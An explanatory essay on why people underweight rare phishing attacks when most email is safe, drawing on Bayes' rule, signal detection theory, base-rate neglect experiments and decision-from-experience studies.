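# Why people underweight rare attacks when most interactions are safe, and what this means for the design of AI systems

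## What happens to people's judgement when almost every interaction is safe?

Users of Microsoft's office software received an average of 117 emails a day in the period to February 2025, according to the company. Suppose an office worker receives that many and skims most of them in under a minute. Suppose also that one email in a thousand is a phishing attack, which poses as a message from a bank, a supplier or a colleague to get the reader to click a link, open a file, hand over a password or send money. The worker would meet an attack about once every eight or nine working days, or about 29 times a year among some 29,000 harmless emails.

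In their first week, a worker may check closely who sent each email and where each link leads. The first two hundred emails are harmless. Each one makes the next look a little safer, and the checks get shorter until the worker skips most of them. When an attack arrives, the worker is expecting another ordinary email.

Psychologists call the resulting behaviour underweighting of rare events, which means that people choose as if a rare outcome were less likely than it is, or could not happen. It appears in decisions from experience, where people haven't been told the odds and rely on the outcomes they have seen. Hakim et al. (2020) use a mathematical model of how people judge emails to measure how far recent emails bias the current decision. Bad experiences can have the opposite effect, however. Jayatilaka, Arachchilage and Babar (2024), in *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails*, found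 that past encounters with phishing could make people suspicious of later messages.

The same situation arises with links, login requests and browser warnings. It also arises with permission prompts, where a person must approve or refuse an action before an AI agent (an AI system that runs commands or sends email on a user's behalf) carries it out. People often call this pattern base-rate neglect, although strictly that term means judging a case from its details while giving too little weight to how common such cases are.

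### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The base rate of attacks is the share of emails that are attacks, here 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. It limits how strongly any single warning sign can indicate an attack. Suppose the worker learns to look for a sender's address that does not match the company named in the message. This warning sign appears in 80% of attacks and 4% of genuine emails, so it is twenty times as common in attacks.

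This worker receives 100,000 emails in a little under three and a half years. The feature appears in 80 of the 100 attacks and 3,996 of the 99,900 genuine emails, so about 2% of the 4,076 suspicious-looking emails are attacks.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this count. It gives the probability of an attack once the worker has seen the feature:

P(attack | feature) = P(feature | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(feature | attack) × P(attack) + P(feature | genuine) × P(genuine)]

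= (0.80 × 0.001) ÷ (0.80 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02

The calculation is simpler in odds. Before the worker looks at the email, the odds of an attack are 1 to 999. Seeing the feature multiplies those odds by twenty, to 20 to 999, or about 1 to 50. An attack is now much more likely, but the worker should still expect the email to be genuine.

The chance that an email with this feature is an attack depends heavily on the base rate. If half of all emails were attacks, the chance would be 95%. At 1 in 100 it is 17%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 0.2%. The feature would have to appear in fewer than about 1 in 1,250 genuine emails for a suspicious email in the worker's inbox to be more likely than not an attack. Automatic detectors face the same problem. In *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for software that recognises phishing websites, every model performs worse as the base rate of phishing falls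 from 5% to 0.05%.

One in a thousand is a round number, and real inboxes are probably safer because filters stop most attacks before delivery. It is hard to say how many still get through. Proofpoint's *Seeing the Full Picture* found that filters missed between 238 and 505 advanced threats per 1,000 users a year, depending on the filter's vendor, or roughly one per person every two to four years. The data came from the security company's trials with prospective customers. IRONSCALES, another email security company, reported in 2025 that older filters missed an average of 67.5 phishing emails per 100 mailboxes a month, or about eight per person a year.

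At 117 emails a day and 250 working days a year, the IRONSCALES figure means one attack in about 3,600 emails, and the Proofpoint figures mean one in about 58,000 to 123,000. These estimates differ too much for either to be treated as settled. The companies define an attack differently, each counts only what its own software detected, and each sells a remedy for what the others miss. Proofpoint itself advises readers to run their own comparison rather than believe a vendor's. Microsoft (2026) reports that its Defender product accounts for 96% of the malicious email removed after delivery, but this doesn't show how many attacks each user received. Still, the IRONSCALES and Proofpoint estimates both suggest an inbox even more monotonous than the one in the example.

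### Hits, misses and false alarms

In signal detection theory, the worker's decision about an email has four possible outcomes. A hit is an attack that the worker catches, and a miss is an attack that the worker trusts. A false alarm is a genuine email that the worker treats as an attack, and a correct rejection is a genuine email that the worker trusts.

The table shows what three policies would produce over the same 100,000 emails.

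| | Treats every email with the feature as an attack | Demands stronger evidence | Trusts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 31 | 0 |
| Misses | 20 | 69 | 100 |
| False alarms | 3,996 | 100 | 0 |
| Correct rejections | 95,904 | 99,800 | 99,900 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Ranking the policies by accuracy puts them backwards. A worker who trusts everything is right 99.9% of the time but misses every attack, while the one who catches four attacks in five has the lowest accuracy. This happens because 99,900 of the 100,000 emails are genuine, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how the worker treats genuine mail. Judging how well a person or a filter copes with rare attacks requires two separate figures, the share of attacks caught and the share of genuine emails wrongly stopped.

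Those shares depend on the worker's sensitivity and criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain both with a picture that carries over easily to email. Imagine every message placed on a line from least to most suspicious. Genuine emails form a hump towards the low end, attacks form a second hump further up, and the humps overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two humps, and it measures how well the worker can tell attacks from genuine mail. The criterion is the point on the line beyond which the worker calls an email an attack.

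If both humps are bell curves of equal width, sensitivity follows from the two error rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. For the worker who acts on every email with the feature, d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.04), or 0.84 + 1.75, which is about 2.6. The worker who demands stronger evidence has the same d′, and so is just as good at telling the two kinds of email apart. This worker has only moved the criterion up, which reduces false alarms from 4% of genuine mail to 0.1% but results in 49 more missed attacks. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that a person who cannot tell the categories apart perfectly cannot reduce misses without raising more false alarms, so the only way to avoid that trade-off is to improve sensitivity.

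A fall in the number of attacks caught can have more than one explanation. A worker who used to catch 80 attacks in 100 and now catches 31 may have become worse at spotting them (lower sensitivity), perhaps through tiredness, or may see the same signs as before but require more of them before acting (a higher criterion). Skinner and Giesbrecht stress that the detection rate alone cannot separate these cases. The number of false alarms can help, because it goes up when sensitivity falls and down when the criterion rises. But if there were hardly any false alarms to begin with, they have little room to fall, and the two explanations can't be told apart. This is a problem in security, where many people almost never report a harmless email as an attack.

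Where the criterion ought to sit depends on the base rate and on what each outcome is worth. Lynn and colleagues write the expected value of a criterion as

α × [h × P(hit) + m × P(miss)] + (1 − α) × [a × P(false alarm) + j × P(correct rejection)]

where α is the base rate of attacks and h, m, a and j are the payoffs of the four outcomes. The two probabilities in the first bracket apply to attacks, and the two in the second apply to genuine emails. As attacks get rarer, the second bracket dominates and the best criterion moves up. As misses get more costly, it moves back down. So a person who understood all this perfectly would also check less in a safe inbox than in a dangerous one, and it takes more than a drop in checking to show that someone has made an error.

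Software can also have its criterion in the wrong place. *CyberCane* (2026), a paper on phishing detection in healthcare, gives the example of a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day and can tolerate 100 false alarms. Classifiers with badly set thresholds would produce about 2,000, and each one can delay an appointment reminder or a prescription notice. The classifiers' sensitivity was adequate, because they separated phishing from legitimate mail well once the researchers set the thresholds using the mail that the software had to sort.

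### What an opponent changes

Lynn and colleagues illustrate their framework with a commuter who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive. The commuter is trying to detect rain, and cycling into a downpour is a miss. The same four outcomes apply to the commuter and the office worker, but the office worker is worse off in several ways.

Attackers can wait until people have stopped looking, and their attacks cluster. In March 2026, by Microsoft's count, almost a third of the phishing messages linked to Tycoon2FA, a paid phishing service, came within three days. A worker who receives an average of one attack per thousand emails can therefore go a long time without one, check less, and then receive several in a week.

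Attackers also change what their attacks look like. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 and found that no single theme accounted for more than 21.3% of them. Most still asked the reader to follow a link. Among fake invoices, however, the share that steered the reader to offline contact, such as a phone call, rose from 6.7% in an archive of 2015 emails to 46.9% in 2025. A worker who had learned to distrust links would have found nothing suspicious in many of these. Some of the students Jayatilaka and colleagues interviewed took the absence of a link as a sign that an email was safe. One student trusted a phishing email because its layout resembled real messages from the university's human resources department.

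Imitation of this kind makes attacks look less suspicious, which moves their hump closer to the one for genuine mail. The worker's sensitivity falls even though the worker hasn't changed. Long experience of genuine mail even helps the attacker, who can copy whatever readers have come to associate with safety.

The stakes also differ, because a cyclist caught in the rain only gets wet. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) is an industry coalition that collects reports of phishing. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) found that criminals who used email to request fraudulent wire transfers tried to steal $61,732 per attempt that quarter, and that the number of attempts rose by 88%. That figure is the amount requested, and many of the attempts will have failed, but one success could outweigh the time a worker saves by not checking thousands of harmless emails.

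The commuter also finds out within minutes whether the decision was right, while the worker may never find out. Someone who types a password into a convincing copy of a login page may notice nothing wrong. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (Baki and Verma, 2021) describes a fictional but typical victim who opens a free book attached to an email, prints it and reads it for hours before a ransom demand appears on the screen. She recalls only then that the message had seemed odd. Many victims find out much later. *Phishing Statistics for 2026* (Swif, 2026), a software company's compilation, cites an IBM figure of 254 days to detect and contain a breach that began with phishing. Few people will connect the damage with one email they skimmed eight months earlier.

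Good security software can make this worse. When a filter recognises an attack late, it may remove the message from the inbox after the worker has read it. Proofpoint reports a median delay of 41.7 minutes before Microsoft's filter detected threats that Proofpoint had already blocked. Removing the message protects anyone who has not yet clicked. But a worker who read the email and believed it may never learn it was an attack, and so have no reason to read the next one differently.

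On the day, a miss feels the same as a correct rejection, because in both cases the worker opens the email and gets on with the job. A hit teaches the worker little more, since a deleted attack does nothing further and the worker seldom hears whether the suspicion was justified. Other people do point out false alarms, because a supplier goes unpaid or a colleague has to send the file again. Nearly all the feedback workers get therefore gives them a reason to check less, even if they have already let an attack through.

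## Is this base-rate neglect, or its opposite?

A worker who stops checking email because nearly all of it is harmless is relying on the base rate. Base-rate neglect, as psychologists defined the term in the 1970s, means relying on the base rate too little.

### The classical experiments

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. One of the men was Jack, who is 45, careful and conservative, has no interest in politics, and likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

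Whatever Jack is like, he is more likely to be an engineer if he comes from a group with more engineers. Before anyone reads his description, the odds that he is an engineer are 30 to 70 in one group and 70 to 30 in the other, which differ by a factor of about 5.4. The description multiplies both odds by the same amount, so they still differ by that factor. Someone who answers 50% for the first group should answer about 84% for the second. Averaged over the five descriptions, people actually answered 50% and 55%.

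When participants had no description to go on, they used the mix correctly, and the two groups answered 30% and 70%. But even a worthless description was enough to displace the base rate. The researchers described Dick, an able and well-liked man of 30, in a way that gave no clue to his profession, and the median answer for him was 50% in both groups.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge by representativeness, or how closely a case resembles their picture of a category. They also gave 114 psychology graduate students a description of Tom W., a tidy, unsociable student fond of corny puns, and asked them to rank nine subjects by how likely he was to be studying each. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although other participants estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The graduate students relied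 on the description even though they expected first guesses based on such descriptions to be right only 23% of the time.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1977), the report behind her well-known 1980 article, Bar-Hillel defined the fallacy as letting information about the particular case dominate the base rate. In her main example, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. Of the city's cabs, 85% are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and a court finds that this witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

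Suppose the witness looks at 100 of the city's cabs. The witness will call 12 of the 15 Green cabs green, but also 17 of the 85 Blue ones. Of the 29 cabs called green, 12 are Green, or 41%. Bar-Hillel put the problem to 52 people. The median answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy, and only about one person in ten came near 41%.

Bar-Hillel argued that people leave out base rates because they seem irrelevant. She gave 39 people the same numbers in a story about two motors in a pumping station. One motor had caused 85% of past breakdowns, and a test that was right four times in five now pointed to the other. In this version the base rate looks like a fact about the motors themselves, and the median estimate of the chance that the second motor was at fault was 40%, close to the correct 41%. But the improvement wasn't dependable, since the medians ranged from 38% to 75% across five cover stories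 with the same numbers.

### Do people really ignore base rates?

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed this literature and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent. Even in the engineer problem, the five-point difference between the groups was statistically significant. Koehler also found that people give base rates more weight when they learn them implicitly or can think of them as frequencies. An office worker learns that attacks are rare by opening thousands of emails, so strict neglect should be relatively weak here.

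In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) had already retested the engineer problem and linked the use of base rates to how people picture the task, including whether they see the descriptions as randomly drawn. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, Gigerenzer (1996) describes working out what a positive result would mean on an HIV test he needed for an American green card. He imagined 10,000 German men. About two would have the virus and test positive, and about 50 of the others would test positive by mistake, so a man who tested positive would have a 2 in 52 chance of being infected, or about 4%. When he and a colleague presented problems as counts like these, people reached the exact answer about half the time.

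Not everyone accepted Koehler's conclusions. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) agrees with much of his criticism but defends laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard. *Direct experience is ecologically valid* (1997) reviews studies in which people learned base rates directly, and rejects the idea that learning them this way makes people's use of them much more Bayesian.

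Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the findings with. In a later reply, *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research*, Koehler (1997) accepted that researchers will interpret the findings differently depending on the hypothesis they start from. A shift of five points is evidence against the claim that people ignore base rates completely, but it is far short of the 34 points that Bayes' rule requires in the example above. Experience probably makes people use base rates more, but they may still not give them the right weight.

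### What the trusting user gets wrong

The mismatched sender address described earlier appears in 80% of attacks, but only about 2% of the emails that have it are attacks. A worker who neglected the base rate, as most people do in the cab problem, might put the chance of an attack at 80% and raise many false alarms. Skimming the email and clicking is a different mistake.

That worker may have treated a one-in-a-thousand chance as zero, or may have overlooked the warning sign and treated this email like any other. Psychologists call it conservatism when people revise a probability too little in light of evidence. Bar-Hillel pointed out that researchers can produce either conservatism or its opposite by changing how informative the evidence is compared with the base rate.

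People can also judge the chance correctly but give too little thought to the cost. A 2% chance of a successful attack that would cost $10,000 is an expected loss of $200, which is a lot to risk to avoid a short phone call.

The popular name fits loosely, because one in a thousand is a base rate and a person who acts as if it were zero is neglecting it. People also judge emails by resemblance, much as Kahneman and Tversky's participants judged Jack. Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, give the example of users who trust an email because it has professional formatting, a company logo and a familiar sender's name. But paying more attention to the base rate would not help these users, because the rarity of attacks is another reason to think the email is genuine. Their mistake is treating the logo as good evidence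 when an attacker can copy it.

### Two security studies of the strict error

In *Stuck on a phishing lure*, New York University researchers Cox, Zhu and Balcetis (2020) studied a different base rate, the share of people who fall for a particular scam. They ran three pilot experiments and one preregistered experiment. Reynolds (2020), in *We think we're better than others at avoiding online scams*, describes the first pilot, in which 146 people saw 12 phishing emails based on real ones. Some estimated how likely they were to follow the instructions in each email. Others made the same estimate for someone like them, a student of the same age and gender at the same university.

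With each email, participants saw the true percentage of similar students who had complied. In one example from NYU Tandon's *It's not me — it's you*, 37.3% of students at another university had clicked a link because they thought they had to before registering for classes. Participants thought they were less likely to comply than someone like them. They used the percentages to predict other people's behaviour but seemed not to use them to predict their own. When the researchers described the emails as legitimate, participants thought they were as likely to comply as others.

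In Scientific American's *Misdiagnosing Our Cyberhealth*, Balcetis reports a study of 432 adults, who on average put their own chance of responding to a scam at 13% and someone else's at about 19%. When the true rate was ten points higher, predictions about others rose by eight points and predictions about oneself by only 3.5. People gave the base rate some weight when judging themselves, but less than half as much as when judging others. The preregistered experiment tracked the eye movements of 160 people, who looked at the percentages less often when judging themselves (12% less, according to Balcetis) and did not seem to realise it.

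These are predictions, and the researchers did not test whether the same people would click. Participants also had good reason to expect to do better than the students behind the 37.3%, because they knew the emails were scams and the students presumably did not. If participants imagined the other person without the warning, that could explain part of the gap. Still, neglecting the 37.3% is closer to strict base-rate neglect than anything the trusting worker does, although the figure measures how often people get fooled, not how often an email is an attack.

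Bhat and colleagues looked for the strict error in attackers, hoping that defenders could exploit it. They recruited 33 men with hacking experience, including penetration testers (people who break into systems to test their security), and paid them $150 an hour. In two one-hour sessions, each man tried to steal files from a simulated company network. He could see two servers that appeared up to date, each with a vulnerability he could use. One vulnerability was in fairly recent software, and the other was in old software that people hardly ever run on a modern Windows server, so an attentive attacker should have suspected a trap.

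The men knew that such software was rare. Later, 23 of them estimated how many of 1,000 updated Windows servers would run each of the two old programs used in the study, and the median answers were 20 and 50. The suspicious server held about 100 irrelevant files in the control session, and in the experimental session it also held about 20 decoys that looked like the files the men had come to steal.

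| | Control session | Session with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Median interactions with the suspicious server | 40 | 104 |
| Average number of irrelevant files taken | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| Median number of decoys taken | 0 | 1 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the third means little because the control session had no decoys to take. The men spent somewhat longer on the suspicious server when it held decoys, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.14). They stole about the same number of real target files in both sessions.

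The suspicious server was present in every session, so the comparison mainly measures how well the decoys worked. The men interacted with the server a median of 40 times even without decoys, which is better evidence of neglect, but this could have been reasonable. Once an attacker has found the old software, its rarity matters less than how often such a find turns out to be a trap, and an attacker in an exercise has little to lose by looking. Scores on a standard questionnaire on base-rate neglect also did not predict whose performance would suffer most. The study shows that defenders can distract skilled attackers with bait, but it is weaker evidence that base-rate neglect is the reason.

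### When people exaggerate a danger

People can also be too cautious about small risks. *Exaggerated Risk* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2009) compared insurance decisions with gambles that had the same odds and sums. The first experiment had 60 students. In one of the choices, one group decided between paying £20 to insure luggage worth £400 and taking a 1% chance of losing it. Another group decided between a sure loss of £20 and a 1% chance of losing £400. In both cases, £20 is five times the expected loss of £4.

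The students were more cautious about insurance. As the probability of a loss increased, the share of cautious choices fell from 100% to 60% for insurance, and from 90% to 17% for gambles. To measure the difference, Kusev and colleagues used a formula for the weight w that a stated probability p carries in a decision:

w(p) = δp^β ÷ [δp^β + (1 − p)^β]

Here δ raises or lowers all the weights, and β controls how strongly they respond to changes in probability. For insurance, the average values were δ = 1.60 and β = 0.69, which give a stated 1% risk a weight of about 6%. For gambles with losses, they were δ = 0.79 and β = 0.72, which give the same risk a weight of about 3%. A stated 50% risk gets a weight of 62% for insurance and 44% for gambles with losses.

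Memory seems to explain much of this. In an experiment, 90 students made the cautious choice 59% of the time for risks that others had rated as common, 40% for risks rated as uncommon, and 32% for gambles, although the stated probabilities covered the same range. Kusev and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 75 students in Tokyo. Where Japanese students thought a risk was more common than British students did, they tended to be willing to pay more to insure against it (a correlation of 0.62).

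These students made hypothetical choices for a small fixed payment, and they always knew the odds, which computer users seldom do. van Schaik, Jeske and colleagues (2017), in *Risk perceptions of cyber-security and precautionary behaviour*, point out that data on security breaches are usually unreliable or don't exist. People also tend to treat rare risks differently when they learn about them from experience instead of from stated odds. And someone buying insurance is already thinking about what could go wrong, while someone opening an invoice is thinking about paying it. The same person could plausibly pay too much for identity-theft insurance and click on a phishing link on the same day.

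### Telling the patterns apart

People often use "base-rate neglect" for two other patterns as well. One is the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The other is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Either could lead someone to click on a phishing link, as could underweighting the chance of an attack. Strict base-rate neglect would more often lead to a false alarm.

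| | What the person has met | What goes wrong | What would help correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict base-rate neglect | Details of one case, and often a figure for how common such cases are | The details outweigh the base rate, so a slightly suspicious email seems almost certain to be an attack | Presenting the numbers as counts, or making clear why the base rate matters to this case |
| Underweighting of rare events | Many outcomes, nearly all of them harmless | The person chooses as if an attack were less likely than it is, or could not happen | Information about attacks that the person's own experience leaves out |
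| Prevalence effect | A long series of cases with very few targets | The person misses a larger share of the targets that do appear | More frequent targets, or a lower criterion for calling something an attack |
| Habituation | The same warning or prompt many times, without consequence | The person responds to it less and may stop reading it | Fewer repetitions, or warnings that change in appearance |

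## Why does a run of safe experiences make people check less?

If one email in a thousand is an attack, an office worker has to learn those odds from the emails that arrive, nearly all of which are harmless. In the early 2000s, psychologists began directly comparing choices based on this kind of experience with choices based on written odds. They found that people choose differently in the two situations, even when the odds are the same.

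### Choices with and without stated odds

Suppose someone can have $3 for certain or take a gamble with an 80% chance of $4 and a 20% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth $3.20 on average. When Kahneman and Tversky described this choice to people in 1979, only 20% took the gamble. In 2003 Greg Barron and Ido Erev put the same two options behind unmarked buttons. Participants pressed one button at a time, hundreds of times, and had to work out from their winnings what each button did. On average, 63% chose the gamble.

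Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, argued that the unlikely outcome, winning nothing, had too much influence on people who read about it and too little on people who experienced it. But Barron and Erev's participants chose many times, while Kahneman and Tversky's chose once, and repetition alone might have explained the difference. To test this, Hertwig and colleagues gave each of 100 students in Haifa three choices from a set of six. Half the students read the odds. The others could sample outcomes by pressing two buttons as often as they liked, without winning or losing anything, and then made a single choice for real money.

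| Option with a rare outcome | Alternative | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, otherwise 0 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, otherwise 0 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, otherwise 0 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 20% chance of winning 4, otherwise 0 | 25% chance of winning 3, otherwise 0 | 64% | 44% |
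| 10% chance of winning 32, otherwise 0 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, otherwise 0 | 25% chance of winning 3, otherwise 0 | 64% | 12% |

Students who had sampled were more willing to risk a rare bad outcome (the top two rows) and less willing to bet on a rare good one (the other four). All the differences are statistically significant except the one in the fourth row. The second row is the closest to a security check, because the choice is between a small certain loss and a rare large one. About a third of the students took the risk when they read the odds, but nearly three quarters did after sampling.

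The students who read the odds behaved like the insurance customers described earlier, who gave a stated 1% risk several times its proper weight. Those who sampled pressed the buttons a median of 15 times in total, or about seven times per button, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest. This happens because a small sample is more likely to contain too few rare outcomes than too many. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a source with a 10% chance of a loss, they should see two losses on average, but about 392 of them will see one or none and only about 323 will see three or more.

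The outcomes the students happened to see strongly affected their choices. In the choice with the possible loss of 32, all twelve students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the risk, compared with six of the thirteen who had seen it more often than expected.

### The naive sampler

People who have seen many outcomes may still draw on only a few of them. Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016), in *Click Or Skip*, use a model of this called the naive sampler, which works as follows:

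1. On the first occasion, a person chooses at random.
2. On every later occasion, the person recalls a few past cases at random. The number of cases varies from one to nine, each number is equally likely, and the same case can come up more than once.
3. The person compares what each option paid, or would have paid, in those cases and chooses the one with the better average.

If a share p of past cases were attacks, one case recalled at random is harmless with probability 1 − p. A sample of k cases therefore contains no attack with probability

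(1 − p)^k

If one email in a thousand is an attack, the chance that a sample of nine past emails, the largest the model allows, contains no attack is 0.999^9, or about 99.1%. Averaged over all sample sizes from one to nine, the chance is 99.5%. In every sample without an attack, checking took time and achieved nothing, so skipping the check looks better. A worker who chose this way would check about one email in 200. To have an even chance of recalling an attack, the worker would need to recall about 693 past emails at once.

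This also makes the worker insensitive to how much an attack costs. Suppose a check takes ten cents' worth of working time and always catches an attack. If one email in a thousand is an attack, checking every email saves money on average when an attack costs more than $100. Under the naive sampler, a single attack in the sample makes checking look worthwhile if an attack costs more than 90 cents, the price of nine checks. If the sample contains no attack, the worker doesn't check, however much an attack would cost. The worker would therefore check one email in 200 whether an attack cost $5 or $50,000.

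The calculation assumes that the worker has already received attacks and recognised them. After 200 emails, about 82% of workers would not have received one, so they would have none to remember. Workers who open an attack without noticing anything wrong remember it as another safe email, which makes attacks seem even rarer than they are.

### Three studies of checking

In July 2008 a lorry driver travelling from Turkey to Gibraltar arrived at Gibraltar Point, a nature reserve on the east coast of England. Roth and colleagues point out that one click on "show route" would have prevented the mistake. On almost any other journey, that click would have told the driver nothing new. They also cite research showing that fewer than 1% of people look at software licence agreements before accepting them.

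To study such decisions without the usual distractions, they gave participants two buttons, "Check" and "Continue". Checking took no more clicks than continuing. In each of three studies, 48 participants, mostly students, chose 100 times and earned or lost about half a cent per point. They weren't told how the payoffs worked, but after every round they saw what both buttons would have paid.

| | Study 1: contract with possible hidden charges | Study 2: text message while driving | Study 3: attractive deal that may disappear |
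|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue" pays | 2 in 90% of rounds, −11 in 10% | 0 | 1 in 90% of rounds, 11 in 10% |
| "Check" pays | 1 in 90% of rounds, −1 in 10% | 1 in 90% of rounds, −10 in 10% | 2 in 90% of rounds, 1 in 10% |
| Better on average | Check (0.8 against 0.7) | Continue (0 against −0.1) | Continue (2.0 against 1.9) |
| Rounds in which checking paid more | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Checked in the first round | 71% | 73% | 75% |
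| Checked over all 100 rounds | 41% | 64% | 64% |

The headings describe the situations that the payoffs imitate. Participants saw only the buttons and the points.

Study 1 is the closest match to the office worker's situation. Participants gave up one point each time they checked. Checking was still the better policy because it prevented a rare large loss, although the point was wasted in nine rounds out of ten. The share of participants who checked fell from 71% in the first round to 54% in the second and 23% in the third, and averaged 41% over the whole session.

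The naive sampler predicts roughly this. With these payoffs, a person who recalls nine cases or fewer checks if at least one of them had a hidden charge, and otherwise doesn't. The chance of recalling at least one charge, averaged over the sample sizes, is 39%. Roth and colleagues' prediction for the 100 rounds is a little lower, at 34%. In the early rounds, many people have not yet met a charge, so they have none to recall.

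In Studies 2 and 3, people checked in almost two thirds of rounds, although checking lost them points on average, so laziness or boredom probably doesn't explain why people skipped the check in Study 1. The buttons and the number of clicks were the same in all three studies, but in Studies 2 and 3 checking usually brought a slightly better result and occasionally a much worse one. In every study, people leaned towards whatever worked best most of the time. Roth and colleagues also consider whether people in Study 1 pressed "Check" at first simply to see what it did. That may have sped up the early fall in checking, but participants in Studies 2 and 3 were presumably just as curious and kept using the button.

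Given these results, we don't need to assume that people who skip checks are careless, but effort may still matter in an office, where checking a link takes longer than ignoring it. Participants in Study 1 also had little reason to look for the better policy, which earned only a tenth of a point more per round, or about five cents over the whole session. People also differed widely. The median participant in Study 1 checked in 35% of rounds, and each person's best-fitting maximum sample size ranged from one to at least 55.

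The speed of the experiment, with 100 choices in under half an hour, may matter less. Roth and colleagues cite earlier work in which consumers chose only once a day and still gave rare events too little weight. Their fourth study, on ways to increase checking, found that small rewards worked better than making checks cheaper.

### Recent events and imagined patterns

The naive sampler is equally likely to recall any past case, but people may recall recent cases more easily. Hertwig and colleagues split the outcomes each student had seen into earlier and later halves, and used each half to predict the student's final choice. The later half correctly predicted 75% of choices, and the earlier half 59%. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the latest few cases, so people who rely on recent cases underweight it even if they have seen it many times.

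How far this applies to email is less clear. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) found that recency depended on whether people could decide when to stop sampling. This suggests that some of the effect comes from people stopping when the latest outcomes seem to make the answer clear. Office workers can't choose when to stop because emails keep arriving.

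People also look for patterns in the order of events. *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) found that for about five rounds after a rare loss, participants thought another loss was relatively unlikely and took more risks. As harmless rounds continued, they began to expect a loss again and became more cautious. Earlier researchers had named this pattern "wavy recency".

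If people treated email the same way, they would relax just after an attack because they would feel that the next one wasn't due yet. That would be dangerous, because phishing campaigns often arrive in bursts. But the losses in these experiments came at random from pressing a button, and people may well react differently to a criminal who has just tried to rob them, as some of the interviewees in the study by Jayatilaka and colleagues did.

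### Overestimating a danger and still taking the risk

People who take a risk may not think it is small. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013), 24 students chose 100 times between a certain loss of three points and a 15% chance of losing 20. The two options were equally bad on average. All the students saw the same series of outcomes, with exactly 15 large losses, and after every round they saw the results of both options. During the second half, they also estimated the chance of a large loss in the next round.

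The students' average estimate of the chance of a loss was 27%, well above the true figure. At 27%, the risky option would lose an average of 5.4 points a round, nearly twice as many as the safe one. Yet in those rounds the students chose the risky option 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the chance of a loss but chose as if it were unlikely.

Szollosi and colleagues reproduced this combination in three experiments with 412 people, but they doubt that people were acting against their beliefs. Participants made 120 choices with similar payoffs, and from round 41 they also estimated the chance of the rare outcome each time. In the second and third experiments, 77% of participants raised or lowered their estimates depending on how many rounds had passed since the last rare outcome, as if the losses followed a pattern they could learn. And 83% of participants were less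 likely to take the risk when they gave a higher estimate.

Someone who guesses each round separately will guess "no loss" most of the time, because that is usually right, and will take the risk in all those rounds. The overestimates have a different cause. When people's estimates vary around a true value of 15%, they have much more room to go up than down, which pulls the average above 15%. Participants said afterwards that they had seen about 15 large losses on average, when the real number was 18. They knew roughly how common the losses were but did not apply this to the next round.

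When Szollosi and colleagues paid people for accurate estimates as well as for good choices, the average estimate moved closer to 15%. These participants also took the risk more often, but the increase was statistically significant in only one of the two experiments that tested it. Taking the risk more often wasn't a worse strategy, because both options were equally good on average. But the result shows that correcting people's estimates doesn't necessarily make them more careful.

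Similarly, a worker could say in a survey that phishing is common and still trust the next email. The survey question is about emails in general, while the decision to click depends on whether this particular email seems likely to be an attack. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments was judging email.

### Do people underweight the rare event, or just not see it?

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that Hertwig and colleagues' results could be explained without new psychology, and showed that a standard theory of choice could account for them once the true odds were replaced with the frequencies that students had actually seen. If a student never sees the large loss, or sees it less often than expected, choosing the risky option is a sensible response to the evidence. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* makes the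 related objection that people who read the odds have different information from people who sample, so comparing the two groups tests more than the effect of how they learned.

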